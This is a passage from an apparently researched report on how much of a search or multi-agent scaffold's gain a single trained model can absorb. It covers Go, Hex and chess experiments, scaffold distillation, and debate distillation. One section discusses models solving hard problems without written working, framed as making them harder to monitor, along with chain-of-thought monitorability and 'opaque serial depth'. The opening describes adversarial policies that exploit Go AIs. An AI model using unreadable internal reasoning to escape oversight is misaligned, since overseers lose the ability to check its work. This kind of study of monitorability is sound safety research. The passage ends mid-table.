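"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes adversaries that were trained to beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, which shows that playing strength is not always transitive. One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by luring it into ending the game too early, but its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits (search steps) per move. Another still won 72% of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Search probably failed to fix this second weakness because the network misjudged the same unusual positions wherever they appeared in the search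 tree.

In this kind of training, the absorption share depends on which search the network is compared with, because the scaffolded system improves along with the network. A fully trained network plays far better than the nearly random searches it was first trained on, so compared with those, it has absorbed more than 100% of the gain. But the search it now guides still plays much better than the network alone.

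### Exchanging search for training in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far extra training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. Jones then tested saved versions of the networks on the largest board, with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions.

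Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the test-time computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position. A network with 100 times more training would thus need about 225 (15 × 15) times less computation per move. If each evaluation takes the same amount of computation, a player that used to examine 225 positions could now play equally well by examining one. More training after that would make the player stronger but could not shrink the search further.

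Whether this exchange reduces total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. If the original training used as much compute as 10 million evaluations, training 100 times longer adds the equivalent of another 990 million. The longer training saves 224 evaluations per move, so it reduces total compute after about 4.4 million moves. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

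KataGo's match against its older network allows a rough check of the exchange rate between training and search. At the rate found in Hex, 30 times more training should replace a search of a little under 60 positions. KataGo's stronger network was 823 points behind the older one when the older one made 1,600 visits. At 150 to 240 points per doubling of visits, the two would have been level if the older network had made between about 35 and 150 visits. That range includes the Hex estimate, which suggests that the rate is not specific to Hex, although the agreement may be partly luck because the games and the networks differ.

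On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's best agents matched a program that plays perfectly. Search cannot improve a network that already plays perfectly on its own. But the training needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued up to 19×19, the size of a full Go board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on 9×9. In games that large, the network stays far from perfect, and search can keep finding better moves.

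### Chess without search

Chess offers a more direct test of distillation. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used as the teacher Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine with its own search method. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A transformer learned to predict these estimates and played by picking the move with the highest predicted chance.

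In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2,299 and its teacher 2,711. That gap gives the network an expected score of about 9% against its teacher. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, but the last doubling, to 270 million, added only 40. In tests on small networks with a fixed number of parameters, adding layers stopped helping at around 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues left open whether greater size alone would close the gap.

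The student network also had some help during play. When several moves looked completely winning, it could drift between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm such positions and choose the move. The network also did not receive the game's history, so it could not recognise a draw by repetition, and separate code checked for one. Training could not have taught the network to recognise these draws without a change to its input.

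The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of similar design. The table below compares networks that play their most probable move with the same networks guiding a search. Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a rating scale and test conditions, so gains are only loosely comparable between other rows.

| Program and search budget | Game | Network alone | With search | Gain |
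|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 5 seconds per move | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| KataGo, 512 playouts | Go | 2,738 | 4,500 | 1,762 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's engine, 100,000 searches | Chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Leela's network is stronger still when it uses its value output to evaluate the position after each legal move and picks the best one. Played this way, it had a rating of 2,418, only 52 points below AlphaZero with its full search. As with AlphaGo Fan, a later network nearly matched an earlier program that used search. Leela's own search added another 440 points to its network's rating.

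In Braun's engine, each increase in search added strength, though by a smaller amount each time. Braun trained a network of 6.3 million parameters by self-play in 2.5 days, at a rental cost of $43. The network scored 1,658 points without search. The first 100 searches per move added about 800 points. Increasing the budget to 1,000 added 469, to 10,000 another 189, and to 100,000 another 137. The largest budget was more than a hundred times larger than any used in training.

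Braun also trained a student with 13.4 times fewer parameters on 20 million of the stored positions. The student rated 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000, so even with 100,000 it was slightly weaker than its teacher with 1,000. In an earlier test, giving both sides more search did not help another small student catch up with its teacher. It trailed by 176 points when both made 25 searches and by 258 when both made 250.

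The training target may explain some of what the network fails to absorb. A search selects the best move for a player who will search again next turn, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this makes the move a poor target for a player who won't. For example, a sacrifice might win only if the player then finds six exact moves. A program with search will find them, so the search recommends the sacrifice. A network that copies this choice and plays on without search may miss the third move and lose, when a quieter move would have been safer. The network's weaker play also leads it into positions that were rare in the games it learned from, a problem known in imitation learning as compounding errors.

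Miłosz and colleagues tried to remove both problems by further training a Leela network with reinforcement learning on games it played against itself without search. The network started at a rating of 2,374, and the best of eight variants gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8. Picking the best of eight probably exaggerates the gain. On the other hand, the training lasted just 2,000 steps, so a longer run might do better. Still, the result suggests that a mismatched target explains only a small part of a gap of several hundred points.

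Training mainly promoted moves that the starting network had already ranked near the top. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the starting network chose wrongly, it had ranked the right move second. The two variants examined most closely corrected none of the 390 positions in which the right move had a probability below 5%. A search can still find such a move, because its bonus for rarely visited moves eventually directs some simulations to it.

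They also fine-tuned a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but became much weaker in actual play, losing 258 points. Puzzle scores alone would have made this look like the most successful training in the study.

A better network also strengthens the engine that searches with it. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela for play without search. When Leela's developers put this network into the full engine, the engine also became stronger and won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Training had improved play without search, and searching with the improved network raised the level further.

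### What the network stores

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that in at least some positions, Leela's network works out some of the moves ahead inside a single forward pass. A network could also choose moves using rules of thumb about the current position, without looking ahead. Memorising good moves would not be enough to play well, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before.

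The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved without search and a weaker network did not. Leela's transformer has a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter the numbers for one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the numbers for a single square into a run on the original board.

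The square where the player's own piece would land on the *following* turn was unusually important. Overwriting the network's numbers for that square in a middle layer reduced the probability of the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much smaller effects. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers identified that landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

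These puzzles are harder and more tactical than ordinary positions, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they do not show that the network compares alternatives as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network evaluates several lines. The depth of this look-ahead depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override the result of the look-ahead. According to Miłosz and colleagues, earlier work had found that Leela's middle layers often compute a winning move in a puzzle that the last layer then replaces with a safer one.

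So the network has absorbed some of the search's procedure as well as its conclusions, but in a limited form. It has only 15 layers to look ahead with, while a search with 100,000 simulations can run the whole network 100,000 times and use each result to choose where to look next. The theory of fixed-depth networks suggests that the network alone should play worse than the search, but no theorem gives the size of the gap in Elo points.

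Giving a network more steps can narrow the gap. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a small chess model to predict the next few moves and the positions between them, refining the whole sequence over 20 passes before it played. With 100,000 training games, it reached a rating of 1,995, compared with 1,467 for an ordinary network trained to predict only the next move. It was still about 700 points below Stockfish, which had supplied its training data. The gain depended on predicting positions as well as moves. In a smaller experiment, the model chose the right move 41% of the time when it predicted both, but only 15% when it predicted moves alone, compared with 22% for the ordinary network.

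### How far the lesson carries to language tasks

AlphaGo Zero's training works because its search reliably plays better than its network. This advantage depends partly on Go's exact rules, which let a program determine the position after any move with very little computation. A language model can often only estimate the effects of sending an email or changing a large program, and a search that relies on wrong estimates may select a worse action than the model's first choice.

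A search also needs an accurate way to evaluate the positions it reaches. Ye and colleagues gave their ordinary chess network a search of 100 simulations per move, guided by a weak value network, and its rating went from 1,467 to 1,469. The rules were exact, but the search produced almost no improvement for the network to be trained on. Many language tasks have a similar weakness, because there is no dependable way to score a half-finished essay or business plan.

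In Go, even a network that judges positions poorly improves with training, because every finished game has a certain winner. But an earlier version of Braun's chess engine stopped very long games at a fixed length and used a shallow search's estimate as the result. It also left most late positions out of training, so the network got worse at finishing games it was winning. More games then reached the limit, until over a third of new training examples had unreliable labels. Play recovered after Braun restored the late positions, ran a full search wherever a game was cut short and changed several other settings at the same time. Open-ended language tasks may have no true result to use as a label.

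Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests are most like board games, because a computer can check the result. But developers still need a supply of suitable problems, while a Go program creates new ones by playing itself.

Board games probably understate, in one respect, how much a language model can absorb. Most of the networks in these comparisons must pick a move after a single forward pass, or one per legal move. A language model can be trained to try out and reject approaches in its chain of thought. A fair counterpart in chess would be a network that could write out its analysis before moving.

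## Training language models to do search and checking on their own

A developer can write out a search as text, including its dead ends, and train a language model to produce such text without the search program. Gai and colleagues, who proved the theorem on reachability, also tested this approach on two puzzles small enough to train every model from scratch.

### Two puzzles and two scaffolds

In the first puzzle, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds and must close each opening bracket with one of the same kind, in the right order. For example, ([]) is valid but ([)] is not. The four kinds make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the brackets in the training data. One test keeps these frequencies and a second reverses them. The second test is out of distribution, meaning its mix of problems differs from that of the training data. The rule for closing brackets is the same in both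 tests, so a model that had fully learned it would do equally well on both.

The second puzzle is a small version of Sokoban, in which the player must push a box onto a target on a 5×5 grid with up to three walls. Solutions take 3 to 15 moves. Short solutions are the most common in training, and long ones in the out-of-distribution test.

The underlying model was a two-layer transformer with 0.68 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a modest language model. It learned only from correct examples. Gai and colleagues then placed it in a search scaffold.

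One scaffold used verifier-guided backtracking on both puzzles. The model proposes a step *a* from the current state *s*. A verifier estimates *V*, the chance that the model would reach a valid solution if it carried on alone, and the scaffold takes the step back with probability

*p* = max(ε, 1 − *V*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*))

where *V*(*s*) is the chance before the step, *V*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after it, and ε is a small minimum. Suppose the model would solve a puzzle 80% of the time from its current position, but only 20% of the time after pushing the box against a wall. The scaffold then undoes the push with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. If the push had raised the chance to 90%, the scaffold would almost always have kept it.

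The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, was A* search, a standard method for finding routes. At each step, it explores the position with the lowest sum of the moves made so far and the box's distance from the target. From each position, the scaffold follows only the two moves that the model rates most likely. This makes the record of the search about 36% shorter than with ordinary A*, and the search still finds the shortest solutions.

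### Students the same size as the underlying model

Gai and colleagues converted each scaffold's runs into text. For backtracking, each step became two tokens. The first was the verifier's score, rounded to one of ten levels, and the second was either the chosen move or a token meaning "go back". They then used this text to train student models of the same size as the underlying model. Some students started from random weights and others from the underlying model's weights. During testing, the students had no scaffold or verifier and had to generate the whole search themselves, including the scores.

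The students that started from random weights did worse than the underlying model, which had not been trained on any searches. Those that started from the underlying model's weights ended up at about its level, so their absorption share was close to zero. The teachers did far better, with the A* scaffold solving 99% of puzzles from the familiar mix and 98% of those out of distribution.

Many changes to the training made little difference. When correct solutions made up the first 30% of the training mix, accuracy rose quickly, but only back to the underlying model's level, and further correct solutions added almost nothing. Increasing the transcripts from 1,000 to 20,000 barely changed the result, and increasing the training steps from 3,000 to 8,000 added a few points. Drawing some transcripts from the out-of-distribution puzzles helped slightly on those puzzles but left the gap to the teacher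 about the same. Gai and colleagues also tried leaving the scores out of the transcripts and replacing the verifier with a trained classifier. The student stayed below its teacher with all of these changes.

The comparison was demanding for the student. In one version, the verifier estimated *V* by having the underlying model play the puzzle out repeatedly and counting its successes. It used 1,000 playthroughs when Gai and colleagues tested the teacher, while the student had to write a comparable score after a single forward pass. The transcripts were also noisier than the search they represented, because the verifier used only one playthrough per estimate when it produced them, so each score was either 0 or 1. This noise cannot explain the whole gap, since the students of the A* scaffold also failed and that scaffold's scores are exact.

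### Larger students, simpler scaffolds and longer chains

Increasing the student's size helped much more than changing its data. Gai and colleagues trained students with between 0.1 million and 11.5 million parameters on the same transcripts. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students overtook the teacher on both tests. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13, but no student matched the teacher. Some of this improvement probably comes from size rather than absorption.

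They then simplified the scaffold. In the bracket task, a verifier now flags the latest bracket if it is a mistake, and the scaffold deletes the last four brackets and lets the model write them again. The scaffold no longer keeps a running estimate of success or a list of positions. The student learns to write the "go back" token itself, but a small program still has to carry out the deletion.

Gai and colleagues report that a student of the original size recovered the teacher's accuracy on the familiar mix. Their detailed results are less encouraging. Those results include a teacher with a perfect verifier and some students that never saw a scaffold's transcripts. These students instead trained on correct strings with deliberate mistakes added, each followed by a "go back" token and a correction.

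| System | Familiar mix | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Scaffold with perfect verifier | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student, transcripts from the familiar mix | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Student, a quarter of transcripts out of distribution | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| Student, random mistakes inserted, no scaffold | 96.3% | 68.3% |

The better of the two distilled students had an absorption share of 47% on the familiar mix, where there was little to gain, and only 12% out of distribution. The student trained on inserted mistakes did about as well, so the useful lesson seems to have been that a mistake can be followed by a correction, which a student can learn without a scaffold. The student lacked the verifier's ability to spot mistakes among unfamiliar strings.

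The third experiment varied the length of the chain of thought. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10. To work out (3 + 9) × 5 − 4, the model writes 1 for 3 + 9, then 5 for 1 × 5, then 1 for 5 − 4. Each test problem had 20 operations. Gai and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to write the first *L* steps and then the final answer, with *L* anywhere from 0 to 20.

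The scaffold for this task sampled 16 candidates for each step, and a verifier with access to the true solution picked a correct one. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete 20 steps alone about once in a million attempts, but with 16 candidates, at least one is right 99.998% of the time at each step. With the scaffold, accuracy was high for every *L*. Without it, models trained on short chains did far worse, until accuracy jumped between *L* = 18 and *L* = 19. At *L* = 19 and *L* = 20, the model alone matched the scaffolded system.

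After 19 written steps, the model has only one operation left to do as it gives its answer. After 18 it has two, which the small network apparently could not combine reliably. The result shows that written steps can replace this scaffold. But the models were trained on true solutions rather than the scaffold's transcripts, so they learned nothing from the scaffold itself.

### An earlier success with written searches

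Two years earlier, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had trained a much larger student on written searches in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, with better results. They used Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers using simple arithmetic to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. Finding it usually takes several false starts.

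Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters on 500,000 search transcripts, which ordinary programs had produced using 12 search strategies. Only 57% of the transcripts reached the target. They trained another model on 500,000 correct solutions with no false starts. On new problems, the first model solved 51.3% and the second 25.7%, so training on failed attempts and recoveries helped more than training on a larger number of perfect solutions.

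The model trained on searches came close to the average performance of the programs it had learned from, even though the programs had exact arithmetic and the model did its own, making about two errors per transcript. It had about 370 times as many parameters as Gai and colleagues' small students and trained on at least 25 times as many transcripts. This fits their finding that size matters. However, the programs this model learned from were deliberately weak, which made them easier to match.

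Two methods of further training then improved the model beyond what it had learned from its transcripts. In one, the model attempted the training problems, and Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned it on its correct attempts. Repeating this cycle three times added about five points. The other, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewarded short solutions, added about six. The improved models solved around 36% of a set of problems that the programs had failed to solve when producing the training data. They also solved about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

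The length of the transcripts limited the experiment. The model had a context of 4,096 tokens, and a search over five numbers instead of four could take 60,000. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), points out that the original programs used rules of thumb to keep their searches short and solved fewer problems as a result. A developer who wants transcripts that fit into the student's context may have to use a weaker teacher.

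### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues' last distillation experiment used a pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The scaffold is a tree of calls to the model. Calls at the bottom level each write a solution independently. Each call above them receives a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one, and the call at the top gives the final answer. The scaffold has no verifier. A tree with four branches at each point and three levels above the first solutions, for example, takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

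To train a student, they kept only the runs with a correct final answer and joined all the solutions from each into one long transcript. The student, again Qwen3-1.7B, learned to write the whole transcript in one go. The training runs came from 1,500 problems, and the test used 500 others.

The model alone solved about 31% of the test problems, the students about 36%, and the 85-call scaffold 43.6%. The absorption share is therefore (36 − 31) / (43.6 − 31), or about 40%. If each system answered each problem once, chance could move any of these scores by about four points in either direction, so the true share might be well below or above 40%.

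The share also depends heavily on tree size. With small trees, a student recovered most of the scaffold's gain. As the trees grew, the scaffold kept improving but the students did not, and students trained on trees with three levels did much worse than the rest. The 40% figure therefore comes from comparing the best scaffold with students trained on smaller trees. A student trained to copy the 85-call scaffold absorbed less.

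Training more of the model's parameters hardly helped. Gai and colleagues had mostly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Enlarging these matrices gained 2.2 points, and training all the weights still left the student well below its teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher, though it was also more capable before training.

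Qwen3-1.7B can also write a long chain of thought before it answers, but Gai and colleagues switched this mode off. The scaffold was therefore supplying second attempts and revisions that the model's developers had already trained it to make in that mode. Another experiment by Gai and colleagues is relevant to how much the scaffold would add with the mode switched on.

That experiment used QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for olympiad problems and reasons at length before answering. Its developers had trained it on proofs from a 685-billion-parameter model and then with reinforcement learning. Gai and colleagues put it into trees of different sizes and tested it on 300 problems of medium difficulty. Trees with five to seven calls did not clearly improve on a single call. Only a tree with 40 calls did, but its transcripts were more than five times as long as the context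 they considered for distillation, so they did not train a student model.

Training may already have given QED-Nano whatever a small tree could add. The experiment could not confirm this, because Gai and colleagues did not test the model before reinforcement learning and ran each problem only once. QED-Nano still benefited from a large scaffold. Its developers reported that their own scaffold, which repeatedly merges proofs from a pool, raised its score on another set of olympiad problems from 40.0% to 56.9% but used about 22 times as many tokens.

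### What other kinds of training might change

Gai and colleagues trained all their distilled students by supervised fine-tuning on transcripts. The theory that favours this method assumes that the student can represent the teacher, and they conclude that their students could not. A student with 0.68 million parameters might be unable to run A* search but still able to learn a way of solving small Sokoban puzzles with less computation. Reinforcement learning would reward it for solving them that way, whereas fine-tuning on transcripts penalises any departure from A*.

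The gains in Countdown suggest that this matters, though they were modest. Five or six points would not have closed the gap of more than seven in competition mathematics. But Gandhi and colleagues trained a model that was already close to its teachers, so it had less to gain from copying them, and perhaps from anything else.

Another limit is that each student learned from its scaffold only once. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's developers, Gai and colleagues did not put the trained network back into the search to produce new examples. If they had, the share in any single round might still have been around 40%, but the model's score without the scaffold might have risen with each round. It is unclear how long the score would have kept rising, because in competition mathematics a scaffold without a verifier might soon stop producing better answers than the model already gives.

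### Keeping only the answer

A developer can also run the scaffold, keep only the final answer, and train the student to give that answer directly. The length of the transcript then no longer matters. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this on Llama-2-70B-chat with four ways of adding intermediate steps. The title refers to psychologists' distinction between deliberate (System 2) and automatic (System 1) thinking.

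Rephrase and Respond calls the model twice, first to restate the question in more detail and then to answer it. System 2 Attention has the model rewrite the prompt before answering, to remove irrelevant or biased material such as a user's hint at a wrong answer. Branch-Solve-Merge judges which of two responses is better. The model lists criteria, scores the responses on each criterion in a separate call, and averages the scores. The fourth method is ordinary chain of thought.

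Yu and colleagues had no correct answers to train on. They ran a method several times on each question and took the majority answer. For the judging task, they instead kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. The table gives the resulting accuracy, except for Branch-Solve-Merge, where it gives agreement with human judges.

| Method and task | Model alone | With method | Trained, alone | Share |
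|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 469% |
| Rephrase and Respond, following coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 93% |
| System 2 Attention, questions with biased hints | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 122% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, familiar kind of judging | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 154% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, new kind of judging | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 122% |
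| Chain of thought, school mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | −1% |

The 469% figure also reflects a model learning the task by practice. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the majority vote among its own direct answers, with no rephrasing, it reached 69.5% on the same task. On coin flips, the same control left the model at 54.5%, slightly below where it started, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the scaffold. But the trained model wrote about 50 tokens per answer, so it may still have been writing out some of its reasoning. The trained judge wrote only four tokens, compared with more than 2,000 for Branch-Solve-Merge.

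The chain of thought did not transfer. Yu and colleagues trained the model on 7,461 school mathematics problems with answers but no working, and it did no better than before. The data may be partly responsible, since 43% of the answers it trained on were wrong, but the kind of computation probably matters more. Removing a misleading hint or scoring a response on several criteria is work a network can do largely in parallel. In a word problem, each calculation needs the result of the one before, and a single forward pass can do only a few such calculations. Yu and colleagues note that removing the written steps gradually, an approach Tsilivis and colleagues later analysed, works much better than removing them all at once, though still not as well as a written chain of thought.

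### What models can do with nothing written down

If training has taught a model to reason without writing out steps, the model should do better on problems that normally need written working. Many popular tests are unsuitable for measuring this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that three ordinary chat models limited to 32 tokens per answer still scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and ARC, two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Models can answer most of those questions from knowledge alone, so a high score without written working is not evidence that training has absorbed any reasoning.

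*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) used a model that writes out its reasoning to sort 738 practical problems into those that could be solved in one pass and those that needed intermediate steps. Models that answer in a single pass did well on the first group but scored 21 to 38 percentage points lower on the second. On the second group, models with 27 billion parameters got 62% to 70% right, and those with 4 or 9 billion got 53% to 60%.

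The same paper compared one-pass models built on two versions of an underlying model, one of which had been trained in written reasoning. The version trained to reason had no advantage on the practical problems, which suggests that the training had not improved what the network does within a pass. The 4-billion-parameter models scored 87.2% and 87.4%, and the 9-billion-parameter models both scored 90.1%. On a separate set of questions about the final state of a process, the version trained to reason did worse, scoring 50% against 70% at the smaller size. So a model can learn a procedure with written steps and gain nothing from it when it has to answer immediately.

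*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit on what training can absorb. It argues that a model trained to internalise its chain of thought has the same upper bound as a model that never had one, because both answer in one pass. Extra tokens without content do not raise the bound. The bound also affects checking. A verifier that grades each step of a solution in a single pass cannot reliably judge a step that conceals a long calculation, unless it repeats the calculation. A developer who trains a scaffold's checks into a quick verifier should therefore expect it to miss some of the errors that slower checking would catch.

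The ceiling may nevertheless be rising fast for the largest models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hardest mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best of the earlier models.

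Learning to do silently what earlier models had to write out may explain only part of this jump. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times per token, as Shapiro's small model did. If the report is right, part of the jump comes from giving the network more steps, and training alone might never have brought a model of the old design to the same level.

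Better pretraining also seems to play a large part. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also helped. Neither better pretraining nor these changes involve copying a scaffold, although pretraining data may by now contain a good deal of reasoning that other models wrote.

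One way to separate these causes is to measure how many sequential steps an architecture allows before the model has to write something readable. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this idea, which comes from Google DeepMind, into a practical measure. It is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through readable text. An ordinary 60-layer transformer has a path of about 60 layers for each token, and one that runs all of its layers four times has a path of about 240. If a new model with the same depth solves much harder problems without writing out its reasoning, better training is the likely explanation. If the depth has also quadrupled, the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of depth.

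## Training one model to replace several agents

Many scaffolds divide a task among agents, each of which is a series of model calls with its own instructions and context. The agents often all run on the same model, so it isn't obvious why several should do better than one. There are four likely reasons, and training should be able to give a single model some of these advantages more easily than others.

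Specialised prompts give each agent a focus, such as writing code or looking for bugs. A single model can learn these roles from examples, or follow all the instructions in one longer prompt. It can also learn some of the knowledge that different underlying models bring to a team, as far as its size allows.

Independent samples help because agents that can't see each other's work make partly different mistakes. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. One model writing three answers in a row would probably repeat its first mistake. But training can teach it to give the majority's answer immediately, which helps when the right answer is already the most common one.

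Agents with separate contexts don't have to read each other's failed attempts. Training may make a single model better at ignoring its own failed attempts, but they still take up space in its context, and a long enough task won't fit in one context.

### Merging agents by prompt alone

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turns each agent's role into a "skill", a named set of instructions that a single agent can select. Li proposes that the merged agent can reproduce the team exactly, with the same probability for every output, only if three conditions hold: the agents' steps can be put in order without losing information, each agent's output depends only on a history they all share, and all the agents use the same underlying model. Li applies these conditions to six common designs.

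| Design | How the agents work | Can one agent replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each passes its result to the next | Yes |
| Router and workers | One assigns the parts, others do them, another combines the results | Yes |
| Iterative refinement | A writer and a critic take turns | Yes |
| Debate | Opponents argue against each other | No |
| Parallel sampling | Each answers independently and the best answer wins | No |
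| Private information | Each knows something that the others cannot see | No |

Li tested one example of each of the three designs that qualify, using GPT-4o-mini. On school mathematics, three agents in sequence split up the problem, solved it and verified the solution, with 94% accuracy. A single call prompted to do all three stages scored 92%. On questions that require combining several facts, a single call scored 88% and a team of four agents 84%. Both versions scored 100% on a programming test, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax. The single-call versions used about 54% fewer tokens on average, mostly because separate agents have to reread the task and each other's results.

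Li changed only the prompts in this test, so the result does not show what training can absorb, but it suggests that separate calls were unnecessary for these short tasks. The roles may have been unnecessary too, since Li did not compare either version with a plain prompt.

A merged agent also has to choose the right skill at each step. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose correctly more than 90% of the time when they had up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time when they had 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but their accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower with ten pairs of similar ones.

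### What a model can learn from debates

Li's argument against merging debates and parallel samples into one model is about whether the model could reproduce them exactly. But a trained model would only have to answer as well as the team, and it could do so by a different method.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, trained small models on their own debates. Three copies of a model answered a problem, read each other's reasoning and answered again. Training then raised the probability of reasoning that led to the majority's final answer relative to reasoning that led to other answers, so it required no answer key.

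On competition mathematics, Llama-8B scored 22.9% alone and 32.8% in an untrained debate. After training it scored 46.0% alone, an absorption share of 234%. The trained model reached 59.7% when it debated copies of itself, so debate's advantage over a single answer grew from 9.9 points to 13.7. As with AlphaGo Zero, the trained model alone outperformed the old scaffolded system but still benefited from the scaffold.

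Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the 256-token limit. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the smallest model scored 0.5% before training. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. After a reported gain of 16.3 points, it still scored below 25%. Samanta and colleagues found that improvements persisted without the token limit, so learning to be brief explains only part of the improvement.

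The researchers also trained models on a majority vote among independent answers, with no debate. Two versions of this training raised Llama-8B's score on competition mathematics by 3.7 and 7.5 points, while training on debates raised it by 17.1. Debates gave the best result in six of eight combinations of model and test. However, the model may not have learned much about how to debate. When the researchers removed the other agents' arguments from the training examples, Llama-8B's score on school mathematics when answering alone fell by only 1.9 points. Debates may have helped mainly by improving the choice of which answers to reward.

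So Li is right that one context cannot exactly reproduce independent samples, but this does not prevent training from absorbing the accuracy they add.

### AgentArk and the effect of a stronger teacher

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 120 experiments on distilling debates into single models. Five copies of a teacher model solved each problem, then read each other's solutions and revised their own, for up to three rounds. A 72-billion-parameter model checked the final answers against the correct ones. This left about two million correct solutions to 342,000 questions, including some in which a copy made a mistake and then corrected it.

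They trained student models in three ways. In the simplest, the student learned to write a correct solution with its reasoning. In the second, it learned from up to three correct solutions per problem, which the 72-billion-parameter model had chosen because they took different approaches.

The most elaborate method, process-aware distillation, began by training a reward model to give higher scores to individual steps that were more consistent with the debate's consensus. The student then wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning made those that scored above the group's average more likely. For a student with 8 billion parameters, this took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, whereas the simplest method took about six hours on one.

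Luo and colleagues report that distillation improved single models by 4.8% on average, leaving them only slightly below the debates. Gains averaged 4–6% in distribution, with a maximum of 30%, and 1–3% out of distribution, with a maximum of 7%. The 30% must be a relative gain, because no student model in the detailed results improved by 30 percentage points. It matches Gemma-7B's 15-point rise, from 51.1% to 66.3%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

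Most of the training data came from teachers much larger than their students, so these averages combine the effects of debate and of ordinary distillation from a stronger model. The detailed results in the table help separate these effects. They show each student's GSM8K score before training and its best score after training on debates from either of two Qwen3 teachers, across all three methods and four training sets.

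| Student | Before training | Best after 8B debates | Best after 32B debates |
|---|---|---|---|
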